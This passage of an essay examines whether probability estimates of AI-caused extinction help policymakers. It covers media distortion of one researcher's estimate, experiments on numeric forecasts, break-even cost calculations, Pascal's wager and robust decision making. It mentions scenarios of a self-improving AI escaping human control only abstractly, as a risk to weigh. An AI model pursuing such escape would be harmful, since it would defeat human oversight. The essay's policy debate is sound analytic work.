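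So a number doesn't tell people how worried to be, but the example is also an argument against going back to words. If Khan had said only that she was optimistic about AI, her listeners would have thought they understood her. They noticed the misunderstanding because she gave a number, as the State Department official did when Kent said 65%.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it gave no probability. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the statement but praise its bluntness. Governments can at least learn from it how the signatories rank the risk. But someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it, so it may hide as much disagreement as "serious possibility" did.

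Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that when an AI company's safety lead gives a percentage, the public mistakes it for an expert estimate based on evidence. Alexander thinks listeners who care about the evidence can ask for it. Gold worries that most won't know they need to, because they are used to hearing probabilities from people such as epidemiologists, who have past outbreaks to study. Gold seems right about this, and the misunderstanding is a problem even if the speaker is honestly reporting a belief.

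Gold would rather people gave warnings without numbers. Kent wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible", with no adjective, for warnings of this kind, about important events whose odds they couldn't estimate. He hoped readers would then make contingency plans. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the evidence, extinction from AI is "possible" in this sense. But an alien invasion is too, and a government can't prepare equally for everything that is possible.

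### Whether numbers make people overconfident

Many intelligence officials share Gold's worry. A 2007 US intelligence estimate avoided exact numbers on the grounds that they would imply more rigour than its authors intended. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether numbers make decision makers too willing to act.

They asked national security officials and members of the public about imaginary decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound, while others read that there was a 65% chance. The table shows the average answers of 199 officials on a seven-point scale.

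| | Words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the raid | 5.33 | 4.52 |
| Support for waiting for more information | 3.14 | 4.11 |

Numbers also lowered support for action by an average of 0.45 points among 1,458 members of the public. In another sample of 208 officials, support fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. None of the three groups became more willing to act overall.

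This is evidence against the fear that numbers make people reckless, but it doesn't show that using numbers makes people more careful. In the rescue scenario, Friedman and colleagues replaced "unlikely" with 35% when describing the risk of hurting civilians, although earlier research they cite found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. The numbers for success were also slightly lower than what people usually take the words to mean. Those who saw numbers may have been more cautious just because the numbers described a more dangerous mission.

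Everyone given the rescue scenario also read that the analysts' judgements were subjective and their information was incomplete, so the experiment didn't test how people react to a number without such a warning.

Numbers had a clearer drawback for people producing the estimates. In a second experiment, participants answered questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven set phrases. For a fair comparison, the researchers converted all the answers to the same scale. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. Their estimates averaged 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for officials who used phrases.

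Most of the harm came from weak forecasters. Among people who scored better than the median, the difference between words and numbers was small enough to be due to chance. Training may also help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

### How a number changed in September 2026

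The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" this decade. Kent listed "could" as a synonym of "possible", so in his terms Coxon had not said how likely this was.

Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and added a number: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he also wrote that current chatbots pose a low extinction risk. He worried about superintelligence that could emerge once AI systems start improving themselves.

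The BBC's Newsnight then asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, about the estimate. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes him as saying that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. He added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. If so, it is hard to see why assuming 1% would be foolish, and the tournament's superforecasters put the risk below 1% for the rest of the century.

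NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reproduces Newsnight's post about the interview. The post included Hinton's "Yes" to the 10% figure and the presenter's "oh my God", but left out Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

Hubinger's estimate also changed as other people repeated it. The table compares his post with the headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, and with articles in the Canadian newspaper L’Express and in The Irish Times.

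| Version | Whose estimate | Chance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | Hubinger, personally | More than 10% | Within a decade |
| Maxwell's headline | An Anthropic researcher | 10% | Within 10 years |
| L’Express | Coxon | 10% | Within 10 years |
| The Irish Times | A "whistleblower" at Anthropic | More than 10% | By 2030 |

Maxwell's headline presented a minimum as an exact estimate and dropped the word "personally". L'Express attributed the number to a man who had just resigned, so its readers couldn't tell that it came from someone who still led safety research at the company. The Irish Times combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would mean only about a 4% risk by the middle of 2030.

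The Western Standard article *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'* joined Hubinger's two sentences in the wrong order. Read literally, the result means there is a more than 10% chance that AI researchers believe AI could kill everyone.

All of these versions kept "10%" but left out information people needed to understand it. Numbers appeal to people partly because they are easy to repeat, but that also makes it easy to repeat them without their conditions.

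Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, responded to Coxon by telling CBS News that there was a 0% chance of the world ending by 2030 (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). This doesn't address Hubinger's claim, which had a deadline about six years later. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) quotes Huang's later complaint about Hinton's estimate: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." That is true, but 0% isn't scientific either, and it is harder to defend than 10% because it allows no possibility of error.

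Hinton gave the same range for two different risks within a few weeks. In September he put the risk of "catastrophic harm" at 10–20% and called this a gut feeling, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. In October he gave that range for extinction within the next few decades. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese account of the October interview, reports him saying that he isn't making a prediction but wants people to understand that the risk is serious. He said that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. But the comparison depends on the number, since people do get into cars with a small chance of crashing. If Hinton wants listeners to react to 10% differently from 0.01%, he needs a reason for thinking that 10% is closer to the truth.

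### Attention, fear and falsifiability

Harford points out that people use forecasts to make small talk, attract attention and build a reputation, as well as to inform. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising the forecasts that came true, although his method didn't work especially well. Harford asks whether exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them.

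Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher and the author of *Prophecy* (2026), told The Irish Times that panic over such forecasts increases the danger, because frightened people may freeze or hand power to anyone who promises safety. She also argues that predictions vary so much because people are clueless, so we can learn little about the world from the predictions. Yet she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than a more pessimistic group.

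Removing the numbers wouldn't remove the problems that Harford and Véliz describe. Coxon's post contained no percentage, but CBS News credits it with starting a heated public debate. People still discussed policy during that debate. The heads of several AI companies called for slower development, while Huang argued that existing liability laws were enough. We can't tell from this whether Hubinger's number helped or hindered the discussion.

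Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in a CNN report carried by Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning it must be possible to show they are wrong. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% fails this test, because everyone surviving wouldn't show that it was wrong. But "AI could kill everyone" fails it too, so this objection doesn't favour words over numbers.

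Claims about how AI would kill people are easier to test. Khlaaf points out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, which limits how an AI could reach their controls. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning, says chemical weapon designs are freely available, but laws and supply controls stop most people from using them. Nate Soares, who thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, answers that a self-improving AI would find methods people can't imagine. He may be right, but policymakers can't check such methods because nobody can describe them.

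### Which kind of statement works best

People who hear a number without the reasoning behind it may assume that it comes from data, and if they disagree with it, they can't tell which assumption to question.

A range of probabilities shows that there is uncertainty. A week after the bin Laden raid, President Obama described it as a "55-45 situation", according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). A range would have shown how far apart his advisers' estimates were. But a range alone gives people no reason to believe it. It can also describe either one person's doubts or a disagreement within a group, so the speaker has to explain which.

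A number withstands criticism best when it comes with reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence. People who share Khlaaf's concern can then test some of the reasons even if they can't test the number, and someone who rejects a reason can see roughly how the estimate should change. Stated reasons also make the number much harder to mistake for a measurement, although they don't make it accurate.

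Reporters will often cut the reasons, so it helps to put the most important conditions in the same sentence as the number. Hubinger could have written, "My personal guess, which isn't based on data, is that there's a more than 10% chance that future AI systems kill everyone by 2036." Some news reports keep such details. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* gave Hubinger's number with the right deadline and noted that it was his own view, not Anthropic's, and that he considered the risk from current models low.

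## Whether an uncheckable number can guide a decision

A government that hears of a 3% chance of extinction still has to decide what to do about it. Economists usually compare what a measure costs with the loss it would prevent on average. By that standard, a measure is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

where p is the risk, r is the share of it that the measure removes, L is the size of the loss and C is the cost. Someone who distrusts every estimate of p can turn this round and ask how high p would have to be for the measure to break even. The answer is C/(r × L).

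Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people is valued at $1 million, so that extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. Two hypothetical measures would each remove 10% of the risk. One is a research programme that costs $100 billion, and the other is a restriction on AI development that costs $10 trillion, mostly in lost benefits. The table compares each measure with doing nothing, using the median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 that superforecasters (0.38%) and AI experts (3%) gave in the 2022 tournament.

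| Measure | Break-even risk | Net value if the risk is 0.38% | Net value if the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme, $100 billion | 0.0125% | +$2.9 trillion | +$23.9 trillion |
| Restriction, $10 trillion | 1.25% | −$7.0 trillion | +$14 trillion |

Superforecasters and experts don't need to settle their dispute before a decision on the research programme, because even the lower estimate of 0.38% is 30 times the programme's break-even risk, but the decision on the restriction depends on which group is right.

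The other inputs can matter just as much. American regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million. At $10 million, the restriction would break even at a risk of 0.125%, and the superforecasters' estimate would be high enough to support it. But if a life is valued at the original $1 million, the catastrophe is 50 years away and economists discount future losses by 2% a year, the break-even risk rises to about 3.4%, and the experts' estimate is too low to support the restriction.

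### The difference a policy makes

The formula also depends on r, which is about as hard to check as p. Suppose Priya puts the risk of extinction at 20% but thinks a proposed law would remove only a thousandth of it, while Tom puts the risk at 1% and thinks the law would remove 30% of it. Priya expects the law to lower the risk by 0.02 percentage points and Tom expects 0.3, so Tom has 15 times as much reason to support the law even though he is far less worried.

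r can also be negative. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. If the imaginary restriction made the risk a tenth higher instead of a tenth lower, a 3% estimate would count against it, since it would add an expected loss of $24 trillion to its cost of $10 trillion. Anyone who persuaded Narayanan and Kapoor to raise their estimate of the risk, without changing their minds about r, would only strengthen their opposition.

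People who manage disasters already judge their work by the difference it makes. At a June panel, Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, said that the standard of success is the harm avoided, such as 4,000 deaths instead of 100,000 (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Karger said on the same panel that forecasting researchers should start from the questions policymakers care about. For AI, that would mean asking for the risk with and without a particular law, instead of a p(doom).

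Researchers can study some of what goes into r. They can find out whether companies obey a law, or whether a safety technique works on today's models. But they can't observe how much the law or the technique would reduce the chance of extinction.

### Forecasts that assume someone will act

A low risk estimate may be a poor argument against a policy, because the forecaster may have already assumed that the policy is likely to pass. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 5% if governments do nothing new and 0.5% if they pass strict rules, and puts the chance of their passing the rules at 90%. The overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.95%. If a minister drops the rules because 0.95% seems low, the risk rises to 5% by the forecaster's own estimate.

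The tournament's medians have this problem because the forecasters had to account for what they expected governments and companies to do. A forecast that already includes the expected response can't show that no response is needed.

A reader commenting on the essay on AI as Normal Technology argues that existential risk probabilities are useless for AI, and compares them with the risk from asteroids. If we were sure to deflect any large asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop preparing to deflect them. Scientists can avoid this confusion by estimating the risk as if nobody would intervene. The reader doubts that anyone can do this for AI, because companies already work on controlling their systems as part of making a good product, so there is no natural "no safety work" case to compare with.

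That goes too far, because policymakers only need to compare a world in which a particular law passes with one in which it fails, not imagine a world without any safety work. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave estimates of this kind. Their figures for dangerous AI capabilities were 21.5% without countermeasures and 12% with them, which implies an r of about 44%. The calculation above needs the same kind of figure for extinction, so this one can't be used there.

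### Who owes whom a justification

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, even if everyone agreed on the inputs, a government that acts on a forecaster's probability would owe people a reason, because it has power over them, unlike someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby. They appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

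They think this matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall much more heavily on some people than on others. One example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. A government would have to convince the people who benefit from these models to give them up because of a speculative risk. The break-even formula can't help with this, because it adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who gains and who loses.

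In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a policy should need an especially strong justification if it responds to harms that people only anticipate, burdens people who aren't responsible for those harms, or bypasses normal government procedures. They cite the US government's past restrictions on exporting encryption software, which it imposed because criminals might use the software. The government also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

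The encryption case resembles the misuse of AI, where a company makes a tool and a criminal does the harm. It is less like a loss of control, because a developer whose AI system escaped and killed people would be much closer to the harm than the programmer was.

One reply to the argument from justification is that doing nothing also relies on an estimate. A government that lets companies build potentially lethal systems assumes the risk is acceptably small, and reasonable people can reject that assumption too. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues in Undark's *Risky Science and Public Consent* (2024) that the public should have a say in whether risky research goes ahead, a decision that scientists now mostly make themselves. If people who would lose their freedom deserve a justification, people who might lose their lives seem to deserve one too.

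A liberal can answer that the state should need better reasons to forbid something than to allow it. That view is reasonable about people's private lives but less convincing when some people endanger others. Few people think a government needs a company's consent to stop it storing explosives beside a school. Explosives can easily be shown to be dangerous, though, while people still dispute whether AI is.

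Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on one side. Their essay examines why forecasters might overestimate the risk and sets aside why they might underestimate it, because people use high estimates to argue for limiting freedom. They would give low estimates the same scrutiny if anyone used them to argue for restrictions. But people already use low estimates to argue against restrictions, which can also be a harmful mistake. To justify the one-sided burden, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that restricting AI unnecessarily is worse than failing to restrict it when necessary.

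Their claim that restrictions would increase existential risk could be that reason, and they promise to defend it in a later essay. But the claim is itself an estimate of r, and as another reader comments, they make it confidently just after arguing that nobody can estimate these risks.

### A low bar for a big bang

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts courts with emergency rooms. Courts make the prosecution prove its case because they try hard not to convict innocent people, while emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid sending home anyone who is having a heart attack. Price thinks we should treat warnings of extinction as an emergency room treats chest pain.

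His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber-like seals called O-rings had failed because of the cold. Six months earlier, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned of a catastrophe. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but one NASA official said he was "appalled" by the advice, and another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers.

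NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per shuttle flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger disaster, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle's record eventually settled the dispute. NASA lost two of 135 missions, which would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of happening if the risk had been 1 in 100,000. A dispute about the risk of extinction can't be settled by counting past outcomes.

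Price acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the shuttle engineers had designed the part they were worried about, while AI researchers can't yet examine the systems they fear. Two other differences support the sceptics. NASA only had to wait for warmer weather, but nobody knows how long a pause in AI development would have to last. The engineers could also name the faulty part and the conditions that would make it fail, so the managers could have judged the warning without a probability.

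Price uses commercial aviation to suggest how low the acceptable risk from AI should be. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the human species. It isn't clear what period of AI development would correspond to one flight, and the limit doesn't account for the cost of meeting it. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 10 million, reducing it by a tenth would be worth $80 million on the values used earlier. That would justify some spending on research, but nowhere near a $10 trillion restriction.

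Price and his opponents may therefore both be right, but about different actions. Police can open an investigation on evidence much too weak for a conviction, and a government can likewise study a warning before it has grounds to ban anything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept something like this, since they think it matters less whether forecasts convince every reasonable person when a policy's stakes are lower.

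### Pascal's wager

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God's existence is very unlikely, because the reward for belief is infinite. Some people likewise see extinction as an almost unlimited loss, because it would prevent all the lives that might follow. If L is infinite, any reduction in risk justifies any sacrifice, however small p is.

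This is a good objection to using infinite values. If L is infinite, the formula can't rank a measure that removes 10% of the risk above one that removes a billionth of it. If AI could prevent extinction as well as cause it, the formula gives no answer at all, because it has to subtract one infinity from another. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that powerful AI might avert a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the potential benefits may be as close to infinite as the risks.

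Finite losses can cause a similar problem if p is tiny. A stranger might threaten to kill a trillion people by magic unless you hand over your wallet. If you put the chance that he can do it at one in a quadrillion, he can threaten to kill a quintillion instead. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Nobody can tell a one in a quadrillion chance from a one in a quintillion chance, so the decision depends on a number for which people have no evidence. There may also be an equally tiny chance that handing over the wallet causes a disaster.

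Price admits that his principle could forbid almost anything if tiny probabilities counted, but replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". People buy insurance against much less likely disasters, and no one calls that a Pascal's wager. With probabilities of several percent, the argument doesn't require an enormous loss (L). Even if extinction were a loss of only $80 trillion, which is less than the world produces in a year, at a 3% risk the research programme would prevent an expected loss of $240 billion, more than twice what it costs.

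Critics can still doubt the claimed probabilities. On the original values, the research programme would be a bad investment only if the experts' 3% were more than 240 times too high, or the superforecasters' 0.38% more than 30 times too high. Errors of that size are possible, since rewording a question changed the public's median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by a factor of hundreds of thousands. But this objection concerns the quality of the estimate and is separate from the Pascalian objection.

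Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that a 1% risk to billions of lives would seem to justify draconian measures, such as stopping AI development. Whether it does depends on what those measures would cost. With the values above, a halt that removed 90% of a 1% risk would be worth up to $72 trillion. People who expect AI to cure diseases and make everyone richer may think a permanent halt would cost more than that.

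### Using a range

Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to using expected values at all under this much uncertainty. They think such methods are hard to justify and move the study of existential risk away from best practice in climate science and disaster planning. Several other methods try to avoid relying on a single probability.

One option is to use imprecise probabilities, which replace a single credence with a range. The middle half of the tournament's AI experts gave probabilities between 0.25% and 12% for extinction from AI by 2100. Over that range, the research programme is worth between $1.9 trillion and $95.9 trillion after costs, and the restriction between −$8 trillion and $86 trillion.

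A government with a range of probabilities then needs a rule for making decisions. It could act only when every probability in the range supports action. Under that rule, it would fund the research programme, but the case for the restriction would remain unsettled, which seems sensible. However, the rule also lets whoever has the lowest estimate block action. If the range includes the 0.00002% implied by Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith's six steps, removing a tenth of the risk is worth only $160 million, and the government would no longer fund the research programme either.

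Under a more cautious rule, the government judges each option by its worst expected result across the range. Both restricting AI and leaving it alone do worst when the risk is 12%, so the government would approve the restriction, just as it would if 12% were its only estimate.

### Robust decision making

Policy analysts speak of deep uncertainty when people can list plausible futures but can't say which are more likely. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine a method for such cases called robust decision making, which researchers at the think tank RAND developed. They illustrate it with a study from 2000 by Robalino and Lempert, who wanted to know whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-efficient technology. The method works roughly as follows:

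1. Analysts build a computer model. This one simulated how people choose their energy sources and how those choices affect the economy.
2. They choose the policies to compare, in this case a tax, a subsidy and a combination of both.
3. They set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity and generate many possible futures. Robalino and Lempert used 1,611 combinations of values to represent the rest.
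4. They calculate each policy's regret in each future, meaning how much worse it does than the best policy for that future.
5. They look for a policy with low regret across the futures, search for cases where it fails, and revise the policies or the futures if necessary.

Searching for failures can suggest new options. In a flood-defence example from BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, analysts might think of a new layout for the walls.

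The aim is usually to find a policy that works well enough in as many futures as possible, rather than the one with the highest expected value. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) calls this robust satisficing and recommends it where trying to maximise may be self-deceptive.

The two imaginary measures can go through a simplified version of the method, with three futures that differ in how high the risk is:

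| Risk of extinction | Research programme | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | −$0.09 trillion | −$9.99 trillion |
| 0.38% | +$2.9 trillion | −$7.0 trillion |
| 3% | +$23.9 trillion | +$14 trillion |

The research programme is robust because it loses at most $92 billion and otherwise gains trillions. How the restriction performs depends on which futures the analysts include. It beats doing nothing in only one of the three futures, which makes it look like a poor choice. If the analysts add futures with risks of 5% and 10%, it beats doing nothing in three out of five, even though they have learned nothing new about AI.

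Counting futures in this way treats each of them as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad raise the same concern, that a measure of robustness seems to be the kind of probability measure that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. They think there may be an answer, and they defend satisficing by comparing it to approval voting, where voters can support every candidate they find acceptable. The comparison is helpful, but the result still depends on which futures are counted, as an election depends on who can vote.

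Leaving out probability entirely would be worse. Suppose there are only two futures, one with a catastrophe that restricting AI would prevent and one without. In the first, failing to restrict AI would leave the world $7,990 trillion worse off than restricting it would. In the second, restricting it would waste $10 trillion. A government that wants to minimise its greatest possible regret would impose the restriction, even if it cost $3,000 trillion, which is more than twenty years of world output. As in Pascal's wager, it would do so however unlikely the catastrophe was.

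Robalino and Lempert mapped which policy was best for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that breaks the standard assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combined policy did best when both probabilities were moderate or large. This is a break-even analysis with two unknowns. A government can use it to see which beliefs would change its decision, though not to work out what to believe.

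### Precaution and scenarios

The precautionary principle may not remove the need for probabilities. Winter and Bullock describe an extreme version that forbids anything that might endanger the public until someone proves it safe. Nobody can prove that advanced AI is safe, so this version would require restricting it, whatever the consequences. But the restriction might also be dangerous, because authoritarian states would probably continue their AI research if democracies stopped theirs. Nobody can prove that this would be safe either, so the principle would forbid both the technology and the restriction.

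The European Union uses a milder version that weighs the consequences of regulating against those of not regulating. This is more reasonable, but weighing uncertain consequences requires judging how likely they are, so it still requires estimates of p and r.

Scenario planners write detailed stories about the future and ask how an organisation would cope in each. Mogensen and Thorstad mention advice to use only two or three stories, to keep the exercise manageable. A government might imagine one world in which AI remains an ordinary tool and another in which it escapes human control. The research programme would help in the second world and cost little in the first. The restriction would be an expensive mistake in the first but might save everyone in the second. The stories make the choice vivid, but the planners still have to decide how much to sacrifice in one world for the sake of the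 other. They also judge likelihood when they choose the stories, because they leave out those they consider too improbable, such as an alien invasion.

### Not knowing which way a policy works

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Andreas Mogensen have studied a more serious problem, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness. It arises when we have reasons to expect both large long-term benefits and large long-term harms from an action, and no good way to weigh them. A restriction on AI might give researchers time to make it safe, or it might let less careful developers take the lead. Even the research programme might increase the risk if its discoveries helped companies build more powerful systems sooner. If it raised the risk from 3% to 3.03%, the expected loss would be $2.4 trillion, 24 times the programme's cost.

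Mogensen has argued that, with imprecise probabilities, this uncertainty could leave us unable to say that giving to a highly effective charity does more good overall than giving to an ordinary one. If he is right, a government might be unable to say whether either AI measure is better than doing nothing. But it would also be unable to say that doing nothing is better, so cluelessness gives sceptics no argument for inaction. To compare the options, the government would need more evidence about whether a policy helps or harms, which a more exact p(doom) would not provide.

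### Policies for any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. The break-even formula can account for a policy's everyday benefits by subtracting them from its cost. If the $100 billion research programme also prevented $60 billion of everyday damage from faulty software, its net cost would be $40 billion and it would break even at a risk of 0.005% instead of 0.0125%. If its everyday benefits exceeded $100 billion, it would be worth doing even at zero risk.

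Many of the policies they favour build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they suggest checking orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and using AI to find security flaws in the computers of hospitals and power grids. These steps would help against attackers whether or not they used AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want a portfolio of defences in which alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, is only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part and want to make it central.

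People with other views have reached similar conclusions. RAND (2026) recommends resilience as the central goal of AI policy because leading experts disagree so strongly about what will happen. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are more open to slowing AI down if necessary. They looked for measures that would have small drawbacks or clear benefits even if the dangers of automated AI research prove unlikely. Their recommendations include better reporting by AI companies, as well as technology for verifying international agreements.

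This is a good way to find policies that people can agree on without agreeing about p. It is less useful for deciding how much to do. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Screening DNA orders is worthwhile at any level of risk, but if the risk is 10%, a government that does only that is doing far too little. Resilience also works best against disasters that leave people alive to recover. It could prevent extinction by stopping a smaller disaster from spreading, but how it would stop a hostile AI more capable than those defending against it is much less clear.

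The arguments for these policies also involve probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology* that they haven't tried to quantify probabilities and are describing what they see as the median outcome. They argue that drastic interventions will make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But someone who gave AI a 30% chance of not being normal could accept everything they say about the median outcome and still support a drastic intervention.

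Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate well later. They present this as a strategy that suits many possible futures and doesn't rely on uncertain predictions. Yet they defend the spending by saying that even a 5% chance of making a difference would justify the cost a thousand times over in expectation. For a $100 billion programme, the difference would have to be worth $2,000 trillion, or a quarter of the value placed on everyone alive. The spending may well be worthwhile, but this argument for it is an expected-value calculation that relies on a guessed probability.

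*AI as Normal Technology* also makes reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose a government thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.38% or 3%. If it has to decide now, the restriction has an expected net value of $3.5 trillion. If it could first learn which figure was right, it would impose the restriction only at 3%, and the expected value would rise to $7 trillion. Research with a one in a hundred chance of settling the question in time would therefore be worth about $35 billion. That figure still depends on the government's initial assumption that the two estimates are equally likely.
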